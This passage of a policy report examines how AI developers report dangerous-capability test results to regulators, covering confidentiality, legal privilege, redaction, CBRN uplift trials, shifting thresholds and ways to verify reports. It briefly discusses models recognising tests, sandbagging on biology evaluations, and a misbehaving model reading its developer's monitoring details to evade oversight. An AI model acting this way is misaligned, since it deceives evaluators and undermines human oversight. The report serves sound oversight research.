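| It is commercially valuable | The prompts and tools that get the best work out of a model | Competitors | A law that forbids officials to disclose it |
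| It exposes the company to lawsuits | A message showing that managers knew of a weakness before release | From the company's point of view, plaintiffs and prosecutors | A law that limits how courts can use the report |

Sensitive results need technical protection against hackers, such as encryption, and legal protection against court-ordered disclosure, such as a confidentiality law. Some results also need to stay secret longer than others. A jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, so delaying publication by a few weeks may be enough. Instructions for making a nerve agent remain dangerous, so a delay isn't enough.

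A company could also give a false reason for withholding results. If it withholds a table of scores as "hazardous", an official should ask which figure would help an attacker. Nobody could learn to grow a virus from a score of 45%, though an attacker might use it to decide which model to try.

### What section 705(d) would have protected

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would have kept filings under the BIS rule confidential. As BIS described it, the section bars the government from publishing or disclosing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

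That is strong protection against competitors, but it could also have kept officials from warning the public about dangers. If a filing showed that a model gave dangerous medical advice, officials might have needed a decision from the president before they could tell patients. The section restricts only the government, so a plaintiff could still try to get the company's own copy of the records through a lawsuit.

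A regulator working under a different law needs its own version of this protection, or it may have to release a filing to anyone who requests it under a public-records law.

### Red-teaming through lawyers

Companies worried about lawsuits can also put their lawyers in charge of the tests. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to get or give legal advice. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain how a company might bring red-teaming under this privilege. Outside lawyers would hire the testers, direct the work and use the findings to advise the company on its legal risks.

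Most American courts ask whether legal advice was the main purpose of a communication, so a company can't make a routine test privileged just by copying in a lawyer. After a theft of customer data at the retailer Target, a court treated an investigation under outside lawyers as privileged because the company had run a separate one for business purposes. Eichen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could divide their red-teaming in the same way, with a different team for each part. They think privilege would probably apply, but no court had ruled on the question when they wrote.

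Keeping results privileged conflicts with reporting them to a regulator. A company can lose privilege over a document by showing it to any outsider, including a regulator, and may also lose it for related documents. The risk is greater if the company reveals only the favourable parts. Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing from the exercise, or to keep the material as minimal and general as possible. They mention the reporting duty in Biden's order but don't explain how a company could follow this advice and still give officials a useful report.

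Privilege can also keep findings from the company's own staff. A company that wants to preserve it should show the results only to employees who need them, generally those working on the legal risks, so an engineer designing the next model might never hear about a weakness in the current one.

However, privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. In a lawsuit, the other side can question employees about what a model can do, even if they learned it from a privileged report. A reporting rule could make the same distinction by requiring prompts, outputs and scores but not the lawyers' advice. It should cover every test for the dangers it lists, whoever commissioned the test. Otherwise, a developer could have its lawyers commission the most alarming tests and withhold the results as privileged.

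A legislature could also provide that sending a record to the regulator doesn't waive privilege against anyone else. This would remove much of the reason for leaving detail out of reports, and would be a smaller concession than the safe harbours from liability that Kolt and colleagues proposed.

### Encrypted email and its limits

BIS proposed collecting companies' quarterly notices by email. It hadn't decided how they would send their answers, including red-team results, to its later questions. But even a spy who read only the notices would have learned which companies were planning very large training runs.

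METR advised BIS to publish an encryption key for its reporting address and suggested PGP or S/MIME, two established standards for encrypted email. Any company could use the published key to encrypt a message, but only BIS would hold the private key needed to decrypt it, so someone who intercepted the message couldn't read it. The company would still have to check that the key belonged to BIS, since an attacker who substituted their own key could read any message encrypted with it.

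This protects a message only while it travels. Once an official has opened and saved it, an intruder on the official's computer may be able to read it. METR therefore also recommended strict access controls, secure hardware and software, and automatic defences against phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts. Companies would also need to watch for phishing. An attacker could pose as BIS and send a developer follow-up questions, and the real seven-day deadline for answering would make an urgent request believable.

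Finally, METR asked for guidelines on how BIS could share the information inside and outside the agency. BIS often runs its industrial surveys at the request of other bodies, including the Defense Department and NASA, so a filing could have had many readers.

### Different versions for different readers

Many readers don't need the dangerous details. The Canadian guide from ISED recommends that every evaluator be as open as possible and disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest.

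The guide lists three kinds of material to consider withholding:

- test questions and answers that contain hazardous information, such as how to make a weapon;
- findings from adversarial tests that would help someone misuse the model;
- test questions that could end up in a later model's training data.

The last of these protects the test itself. A model that has already seen the questions may score well from memory, in which case the result is poor evidence of how it would handle new ones. Developers could also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test to make much difference, and they still disagree about how much.

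ISED suggests replacing a hazardous dataset with a description of how the evaluators built and checked it, perhaps with some invented examples. It also distinguishes between three audiences. Suppose outside testers get past a model's refusals in 12 of 20 attempts. The public could learn the success rate and the general kind of request. A government body with suitable security could also receive the prompts, and the developer would need the full details to fix the weakness.

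Delaney and colleagues recommend a separate confidential annex for information about insider threats, such as how a company vets its staff and monitors access to its models. A malicious employee could use those details to avoid getting caught. Officials who need only the test results never have to open the annex. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system might get hold of a report. A model that could read how its developer monitors it might evade the monitoring more easily.

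They add that a company should explain why it left out any kind of evidence that a full report would normally contain. Otherwise an official can't tell whether the company judged a test irrelevant or forgot to run it.

A well-made redaction can let readers judge whether a test was demanding without letting them copy the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps removed. Readers can still see what a good answer had to cover, that the missing protocol ran to about 600 words, and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test.

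Redaction also has to remove the text, not just cover it. When BIS invited comments on its rule, it encouraged companies to print the public version of a confidential document and scan the printout, because mistakes in digital redaction can leave the hidden words readable.

### Having someone else vouch for the details

Some details are too dangerous to publish even in a redacted report, but readers still need a reason to trust the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body then signs a statement about what it saw, called an attestation, which the developer includes in its model report. A developer that does this loses no marks under the standard for omitting the details.

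The value of an attestation depends on its wording. Suppose a developer withholds 40 questions about biological weapons. The institute could truthfully sign any of these statements:

- it received the 40 questions;
- its virologists read them all and thought 35 tested skills that an attacker would need;
- its virologists also regraded 200 of the model's answers and agreed with the developer on 190.

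The first of the three doesn't address the quality of the test, but a hurried reader might treat all three as approval. An attestation should therefore state what the institute received, who examined it, what they concluded and what they couldn't check.

Attestations could also help regulators that have no secure place to keep weapons information. California's emergency services office, for example, could accept one from a national institute without holding the test questions itself. But the office would then depend on the institute's judgement, and the institute may depend on the goodwill of the developer for access to the developer's next model. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model should probably see the evidence themselves.

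### A single store of the worst outputs

A regulator that collects dangerous transcripts from every developer creates a new target. Suppose 15 developers each keep their own, and each has a 2% chance of a break-in every year (the figures are invented). The chance that at least one of them suffers a break-in is already 26%:

1 − 0.98^15 = 26%

If they all send copies to a regulator that also has a 2% chance of a break-in, the figure rises only to 28%. The bigger change is that there is now a 2% chance each year of a single break-in exposing everything, which previously would have required breaking into all 15 companies. The thief could also compare the transcripts to find out which model helps most with each step of an attack. The regulator's store would probably attract more skilled attackers, so 2% may be too low.

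The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It also describes a UK AISI test that simulates the network of a company producing sensitive research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the simulated network in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the institute had removed the safeguards that normally stop the model from assisting in attacks. A real store of sensitive results should therefore be harder to break into, but the institute had spent five months building the test and didn't expect a model to solve it at the first attempt.

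Regulators can best protect sensitive results by keeping less of the material themselves. Even if developers had to attach only the transcripts marked as dangerous, the regulator would still collect the most harmful material. Officials could instead read those transcripts at the developer's offices, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, and take away only their notes and the scores. The Defense Production Act allows American officials to make such inspections and to take sworn testimony, so they could also question the testers without copying any transcripts.

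When officials read transcripts on site, the developer can see which files they open and so learn what worries them. The officials also can't easily compare the developer's transcripts with a competitor's. They could use digital fingerprints to detect altered files, but they would still depend on the developer to let them back in. On-site reading is probably worth these drawbacks for most transcripts. The regulator could keep its own copies of the few it needs for an investigation, on computers with no internet connection.

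### Washington, London and Mythos 5.1

Sharing results with another government adds readers and another set of interests. Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

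A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That makes some sense for hacking, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is less dangerous once people have fixed them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so they would benefit from early warning too. The argument is weaker for biology, where there is usually no quick fix to make first.

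The request seems to have had a limited effect. Anthropic didn't give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The US government soon reversed its position. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute's access still depends on voluntary agreements. Asked by Bloomberg whether it would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology has "to be clear-eyed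 about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

The dispute was about models, but written results raise the same problem. ISED's guide names government institutes in an international testing network as suitable recipients for jailbreak methods. But under BIS's rule, sending a company's filing to the UK government might have counted as a disclosure that required a determination by the president.

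Governments could share attestations when they can't share the evidence. An American agency could tell its British counterpart that a model had found serious flaws in a common type of software, and when a fix would be ready, without describing the flaws. The British would have to trust the agency, which may be difficult at the moment. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report carried by N+, reports that CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the White House could change or suppress its findings. If such an agency shared only an attestation, British officials would have good reason to want to test the model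 themselves.

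## How much can a developer's own CBRN testing establish?

A government that can't test a model itself has to decide how far to trust the developer's assessment. Nobody can check that assessment directly for CBRN weapons, because the only direct test would be to let people build one. Developers instead measure something safer and infer the danger from the results.

### Five steps from threat to verdict

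That reasoning has five steps, and each can go wrong. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | What the developer does | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Imagines a graduate working alone to produce a known pathogen | A real attacker might have help from a virologist |
| Proxy task | Gives the model written questions about laboratory problems | An attacker also needs practical skill, which the questions don't measure |
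| Score | Records 40% correct answers | With better prompts, the model would have scored 60% |
| Threshold | Sets 50% as the level for concern | Specialists average 25%, so the model already beats them |
| Verdict | Concludes that the model gives novices little help | The company adds a search tool a month later and doesn't repeat the test |

One bad step can be enough to make the verdict wrong. Errors can also have opposite effects. Here the written questions make the model look more useful to an attacker than it is, while the poor prompts make it look less useful. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody could tell from the score whether they did.

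Written tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it, because a model probably can't help an attacker much if it can't answer questions that any attacker would need answered.

Developers could rely on low scores as evidence of low risk only while their models did worse than specialists. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas from a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. In a post on running laboratory trials, METR (2026) concluded that benchmarks alone were no longer enough to assess the risk, since models now beat experts on most of them.

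The leading companies had received the virology test results from the researchers months earlier. According to TIME, xAI published a plan to add virology safeguards to future models, and OpenAI said it had added new protections against biological risks. Anthropic included the results in its model reports but proposed no specific measures, and Google declined to comment. All four had seen the same evidence, but each decided for itself what score was too high and how to respond.

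### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether scores on written tests carry over to practical work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous requests.

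The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

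Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models may still have given some uplift. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval is compatible with a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI. The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out that the models made success much rarer or more than twice as common. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

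The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if they had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

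Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI access made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI access helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had finished.

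Other results also suggest some benefit. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but excluding people who dropped out makes that comparison less reliable.

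A developer could accurately summarise these results as "no significant uplift", and a critic as "probably 1.4 times". A regulator would do better to ask how large an effect the trial can rule out. The results make an uplift of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely, but they can't rule out a doubling.

The result was still better news than specialists had expected. Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, which meant the models would more than double the success rate. METR reports that several specialists lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing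 the result.

The trial covered only one threat scenario. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. They were also novices, so the trial can't show how much a model would help a team of trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case.

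### From mid-2025 models to 2026 models

Developers have released several generations of models since the trial ended in August 2025. Whether newer models would help novices more depends on why the older ones helped so little.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If practical skill were the only barrier, a better chatbot would make little difference.

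The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), written for RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' transcripts. They concluded that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that the lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

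That is a good reason not to cite the trial as evidence that today's models are safe. But better advice doesn't necessarily produce uplift, because a novice may still fail to carry it out. No published laboratory trial yet appears to have tested novices with 2026 models.

AI models already give novices a large uplift on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets that both groups answered.

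Zhang's paper and the laboratory trial came out in the same month, and both compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. A regulator who received only Zhang's paper would read that AI makes novices four times better at biology, but the trial found no significant difference. The studies differed most in their proxy tasks, so a regulator can learn very little from an uplift figure without a description of the task.

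### The verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5 and related models

Developers have responded to this uncertainty by assuming that their models can help novices. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

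Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries of its verdicts on its website. It treats all the models in this table as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

| Model | Verdict in 2026 | Main reason for placing it below CB-2 |
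|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Expert red-teamers found weak new ideas and poor strategic judgement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Performed much like Mythos 5.1, with the same weaknesses |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | Less capable than the larger models |

Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1. It doesn't need full confidence, because it applies the matching safeguards anyway. If the models are less dangerous than it assumes, they unnecessarily refuse some legitimate biology questions. A wrong verdict on CB-2 could do far more harm, so that verdict needs stronger evidence.

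The public summary's evidence for Opus 5.5 is a short description of what experts found. The model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users who weren't experts in the subject didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't substitute for scarce human expertise.

The summary includes no scores from the chemical and biological tests of Opus 5.5, nor does it include how many experts took part, how long they worked or whether they disagreed. Anthropic refers readers to a longer system card for its full published results. The last weakness also depends on who is using the model. An error that a novice misses might not stop a team with a specialist who could catch it.

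Anthropic relied partly on its verdict on Opus 5.5 to clear the smaller models. It ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 and concluded that the model must be below CB-2 because more capable models were. This approach saves work and is usually sensible, but a less capable model can still be better at some tasks. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of genetic sequences. Anthropic judged that this didn't change the verdict because the model struggled to use its predictions to design anything.

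Developers now rely heavily on expert opinion because many tests with fixed answers have become too easy for their models. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored so high on many of the concrete tests that they no longer measured its limits. At least a dozen experts also assessed the model's uplift. Their median rating was 2 on a scale that went up to 4, and Anthropic had to decide how much risk that rating implied.

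### Moving the line

The developer also defines the threshold and can change it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, compares two versions of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the later one, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, not a change of substance.

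The new wording came with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, and appears to set a higher threshold. A model that saved a team of biologists months of work could meet the old description without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5. It thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold under Anthropic's previous wording. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2.

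A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, because early definitions were often vague and testers learn from each model which abilities matter. But a developer that revises one just before testing a stronger model has the same freedom to favor a result as a researcher who picks the main measure after seeing the data. It could remove much of this doubt by testing the next model against both the old and new definitions and publishing both results.

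### Grading the model reports

An outsider often can't judge a verdict because the developer's report leaves out how the company reached it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is an attempt to fix that for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. Its writers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- The threat: which danger the test concerns, which results would rule it in or out, and an example question.
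- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, and who or what marked the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools the testers used.
- Performance: averages or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- Comparison: how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable.
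- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report gets partial credit for including the minimum details and full credit for also including most or all of the rest.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. Usually two of the researchers graded each test separately, then all three settled any differences. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

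| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risks | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The companies could improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned partial or full credit for at least one test. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of the evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

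Two of the gaps could have misled readers. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, which suggested that biological ability had stopped improving. But OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picked a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which had developed the test, later used its recommended format of asking for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement because both models were close to the highest score it could measure.

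Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of its earlier models but not with those of people, so readers of its report could see that Gemini was improving but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues looked up human expert scores for the same six tests and found that the model had beaten the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others. For one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.

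Reed and colleagues examined only three reports from a few months in 2025, and their impression was that reporting has become more detailed over time. The standard doesn't yet cover uplift studies or red-teaming, although Anthropic's CB-2 verdicts now depend heavily on expert red-teaming. It also measures only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough description of a trivial test.

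### What a perfect report would still miss

Fuller reporting can't make up for the classified knowledge that a developer's testers lack, and this gap matters most for nuclear weapons. The testers can check whether a model repeats what is in public textbooks. But if the model derived something secret from public information, they might not recognise it, and a full transcript wouldn't help a reader who also lacked security clearance.

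A government could fill this gap by having cleared specialists question the model and grade its answers. The national laboratories in the federal TRAINS taskforce could supply some of these specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, has one section on nuclear and radiological risks and another on red-teaming by CAISI. The drawback is that the specialists may be allowed to tell the developer only that a problem exists, so its engineers would have to fix a weakness without a description of it.

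Classified knowledge matters less in biology, where most of the relevant science is public. A developer can hire virologists to grade its tests, so its finding of no biological danger deserves more trust than a finding of no nuclear danger.

Weak elicitation is a problem for every kind of weapon, since it makes a model look less capable than it is. Zhang found that AI models working alone often outscored novices who were using AI models, so the novices weren't drawing out the best the models could offer. According to Hindustan Times, novices with AI help scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. (Some of the gap may come from differences between the models.)

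The laboratory trial had a similar weakness. Participants received four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. But those who used the models more didn't do better in the cell-growing task, so more use alone wouldn't have solved the problem. METR adds that outsiders can spend months after a model's release building tools that make it more useful, and no test before release can include those tools.

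A developer can describe its elicitation honestly and still have done too little, so it is better to check whether more effort keeps raising the score. If a model scores 30%, then 40%, then 50% as testers give it ten times more computing power each time, they haven't found its limit. Scores of 48%, 50% and 50% would be much better evidence that they had.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it doesn't mention the difference in its reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that models misbehaved less in tests of covert wrongdoing when they reasoned that they were being tested.

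Neither finding shows that a model has hidden its knowledge of weapons. But a model that recognised a biology test could deliberately answer badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score would then be too low. A developer could check the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but would miss any suspicions the model didn't write down. The developer could instead retrain a copy of the model on a few correct answers. If the copy scored far higher than so little training should allow, the model probably already had the knowledge.

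### Knowing the model and testing first

Developers can reply that they know their models best and test them earliest. Their engineers know what is in the training data and can produce a version that never refuses. They can also test a model while it is still in training, months before most outsiders hear of it. Early testing matters when the company's own staff are the first to use a powerful new model.

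This is a strong argument for making developers test their models and for taking them seriously when they report a danger, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that could delay its own product. It is a weaker argument for accepting a reassuring result, because an engineer who knows the model well may know nothing about growing a virus, and the company has an obvious interest in being reassured.

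Outside testers sometimes disagree with the company about what a finding means. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that when the Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested a chatbot, it gave him dangerous advice he hadn't thought to ask for. The company added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told the newspaper that such outputs reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm.

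The first part of that reply proves little. People in Zhang's comparison group could also look up public information, but participants with AI models were far more accurate. A model can find, combine and explain public information that a novice would not have put together. The second part is a claim about what happens in a laboratory, and to support it the companies would need evidence from a trial like Hong's that uses current models.

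Developers rarely have time to collect this kind of evidence before release. METR points out that companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an account of a smaller pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. The earliest tests are therefore usually quick written ones, which can no longer rule out the danger.

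METR's post proposes running large trials separately from product launches, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check whether the quick tests still predict anything. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million, less than the approximately $2.9 million cost of LAB-Bench, a set of written biology tests. Companies that could share the bill could afford such a trial. Finding people to run the trials would be harder than paying for them, since the Hong trial took four people more than a year.

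Britain may soon have a place for this kind of work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it ran uplift trials on those companies' models, it would need protection from their influence.

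Trials run on a separate schedule would often finish after a model's release, so they are useful only if the developer can still act on a bad result. A company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards the same day. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't change or recall the copies people already have, so it would need the laboratory evidence before release.

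## How can a regulator check what it has been told?

A developer could mislead a regulator even with complete and accurate test records if the model behaves differently outside the tests. Volkswagen misled regulators this way with diesel cars that polluted less during emissions tests than on the road.

### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. Regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The engineers put portable equipment in three cars and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways.

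Two of the cars were Volkswagens. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road as well.

Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. When the engineers published their results in May 2014, regulators asked for an explanation. For more than a year the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a supposed repair. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

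A test that Volkswagen hadn't prepared for exposed the fraud. More laboratory data wouldn't have, because the laboratory results were genuine. An AI model might pass a test in the same misleading way without its developer intending it, since some models can recognise when they are being tested.

### Seven ways to check

An AI regulator can check a developer's report in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

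| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and resubmission | Gaps and contradictions | A false account that is consistent | Officials who know what to ask |
| Inspection of retained records | Dropped runs, altered figures | Tests the developer never ran or ran badly | A duty to keep records, and time to read them |
| Statements signed by named officers | Errors that executives find when they check before signing | Dangers nobody in the company knows about | Penalties for individuals |
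| Staff reporting channels | Deliberate concealment | Problems that staff don't notice or are afraid to report | Protection from retaliation |
| Independent audit | Broken promises, skipped procedures | Dangers the company's own rules don't cover | Qualified auditors and a definite standard |
| Government testing | Abilities and behaviour the developer missed or hid | How the company uses the model internally | The right version of the model, with safeguards off |
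| Embedded assessment | Weaknesses in internal systems and practices | Anything off limits, or that evaluators have no time for | Evaluators whom both sides trust |

### Questions, records and signatures

Volkswagen's year of excuses shows how little an official can learn by questioning a company that is willing to lie. Questions work better when several companies have to answer the same ones, because an unusual answer stands out. METR put the same questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, its detailed questionnaire produced information that wasn't in the companies' public documents.

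An official with access to records can also see what a company chose to leave out. In March 2026 METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and could therefore judge whether the redactions in the public version were justified. Another Anthropic report that METR reviewed, on automated AI research, had no specific redactions. It summarised a good deal of non-public evidence instead, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A right to inspect should therefore cover the material behind a summary as well as any redacted text.

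The threat of a penalty only deters lying if the penalty is large enough and the company thinks it might get caught. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by hiding an alarming result. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation wouldn't outweigh that even if the state were certain to find out. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, so the fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of getting caught were above 1.7%:

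$10 million ÷ $600 million = 1.7%

But large fines don't deter a company that feels sure nobody will check. American law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars in the first Volkswagen case, and the company still used the software from its 2009 models onward.

Personal liability gives executives a reason to ask questions before they sign. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must certify its accounts, and can face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify false ones. An AI regulator could ask an officer to certify specific facts, such as "this list includes every run we excluded", because a statement that the model is safe would be much harder to prove false.

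### Employees who know what was left out

An engineer who saw a manager delete an alarming run can tell a regulator what the remaining records would not show. The Future of Life Institute and IAPS both wanted BIS to accept such reports directly.
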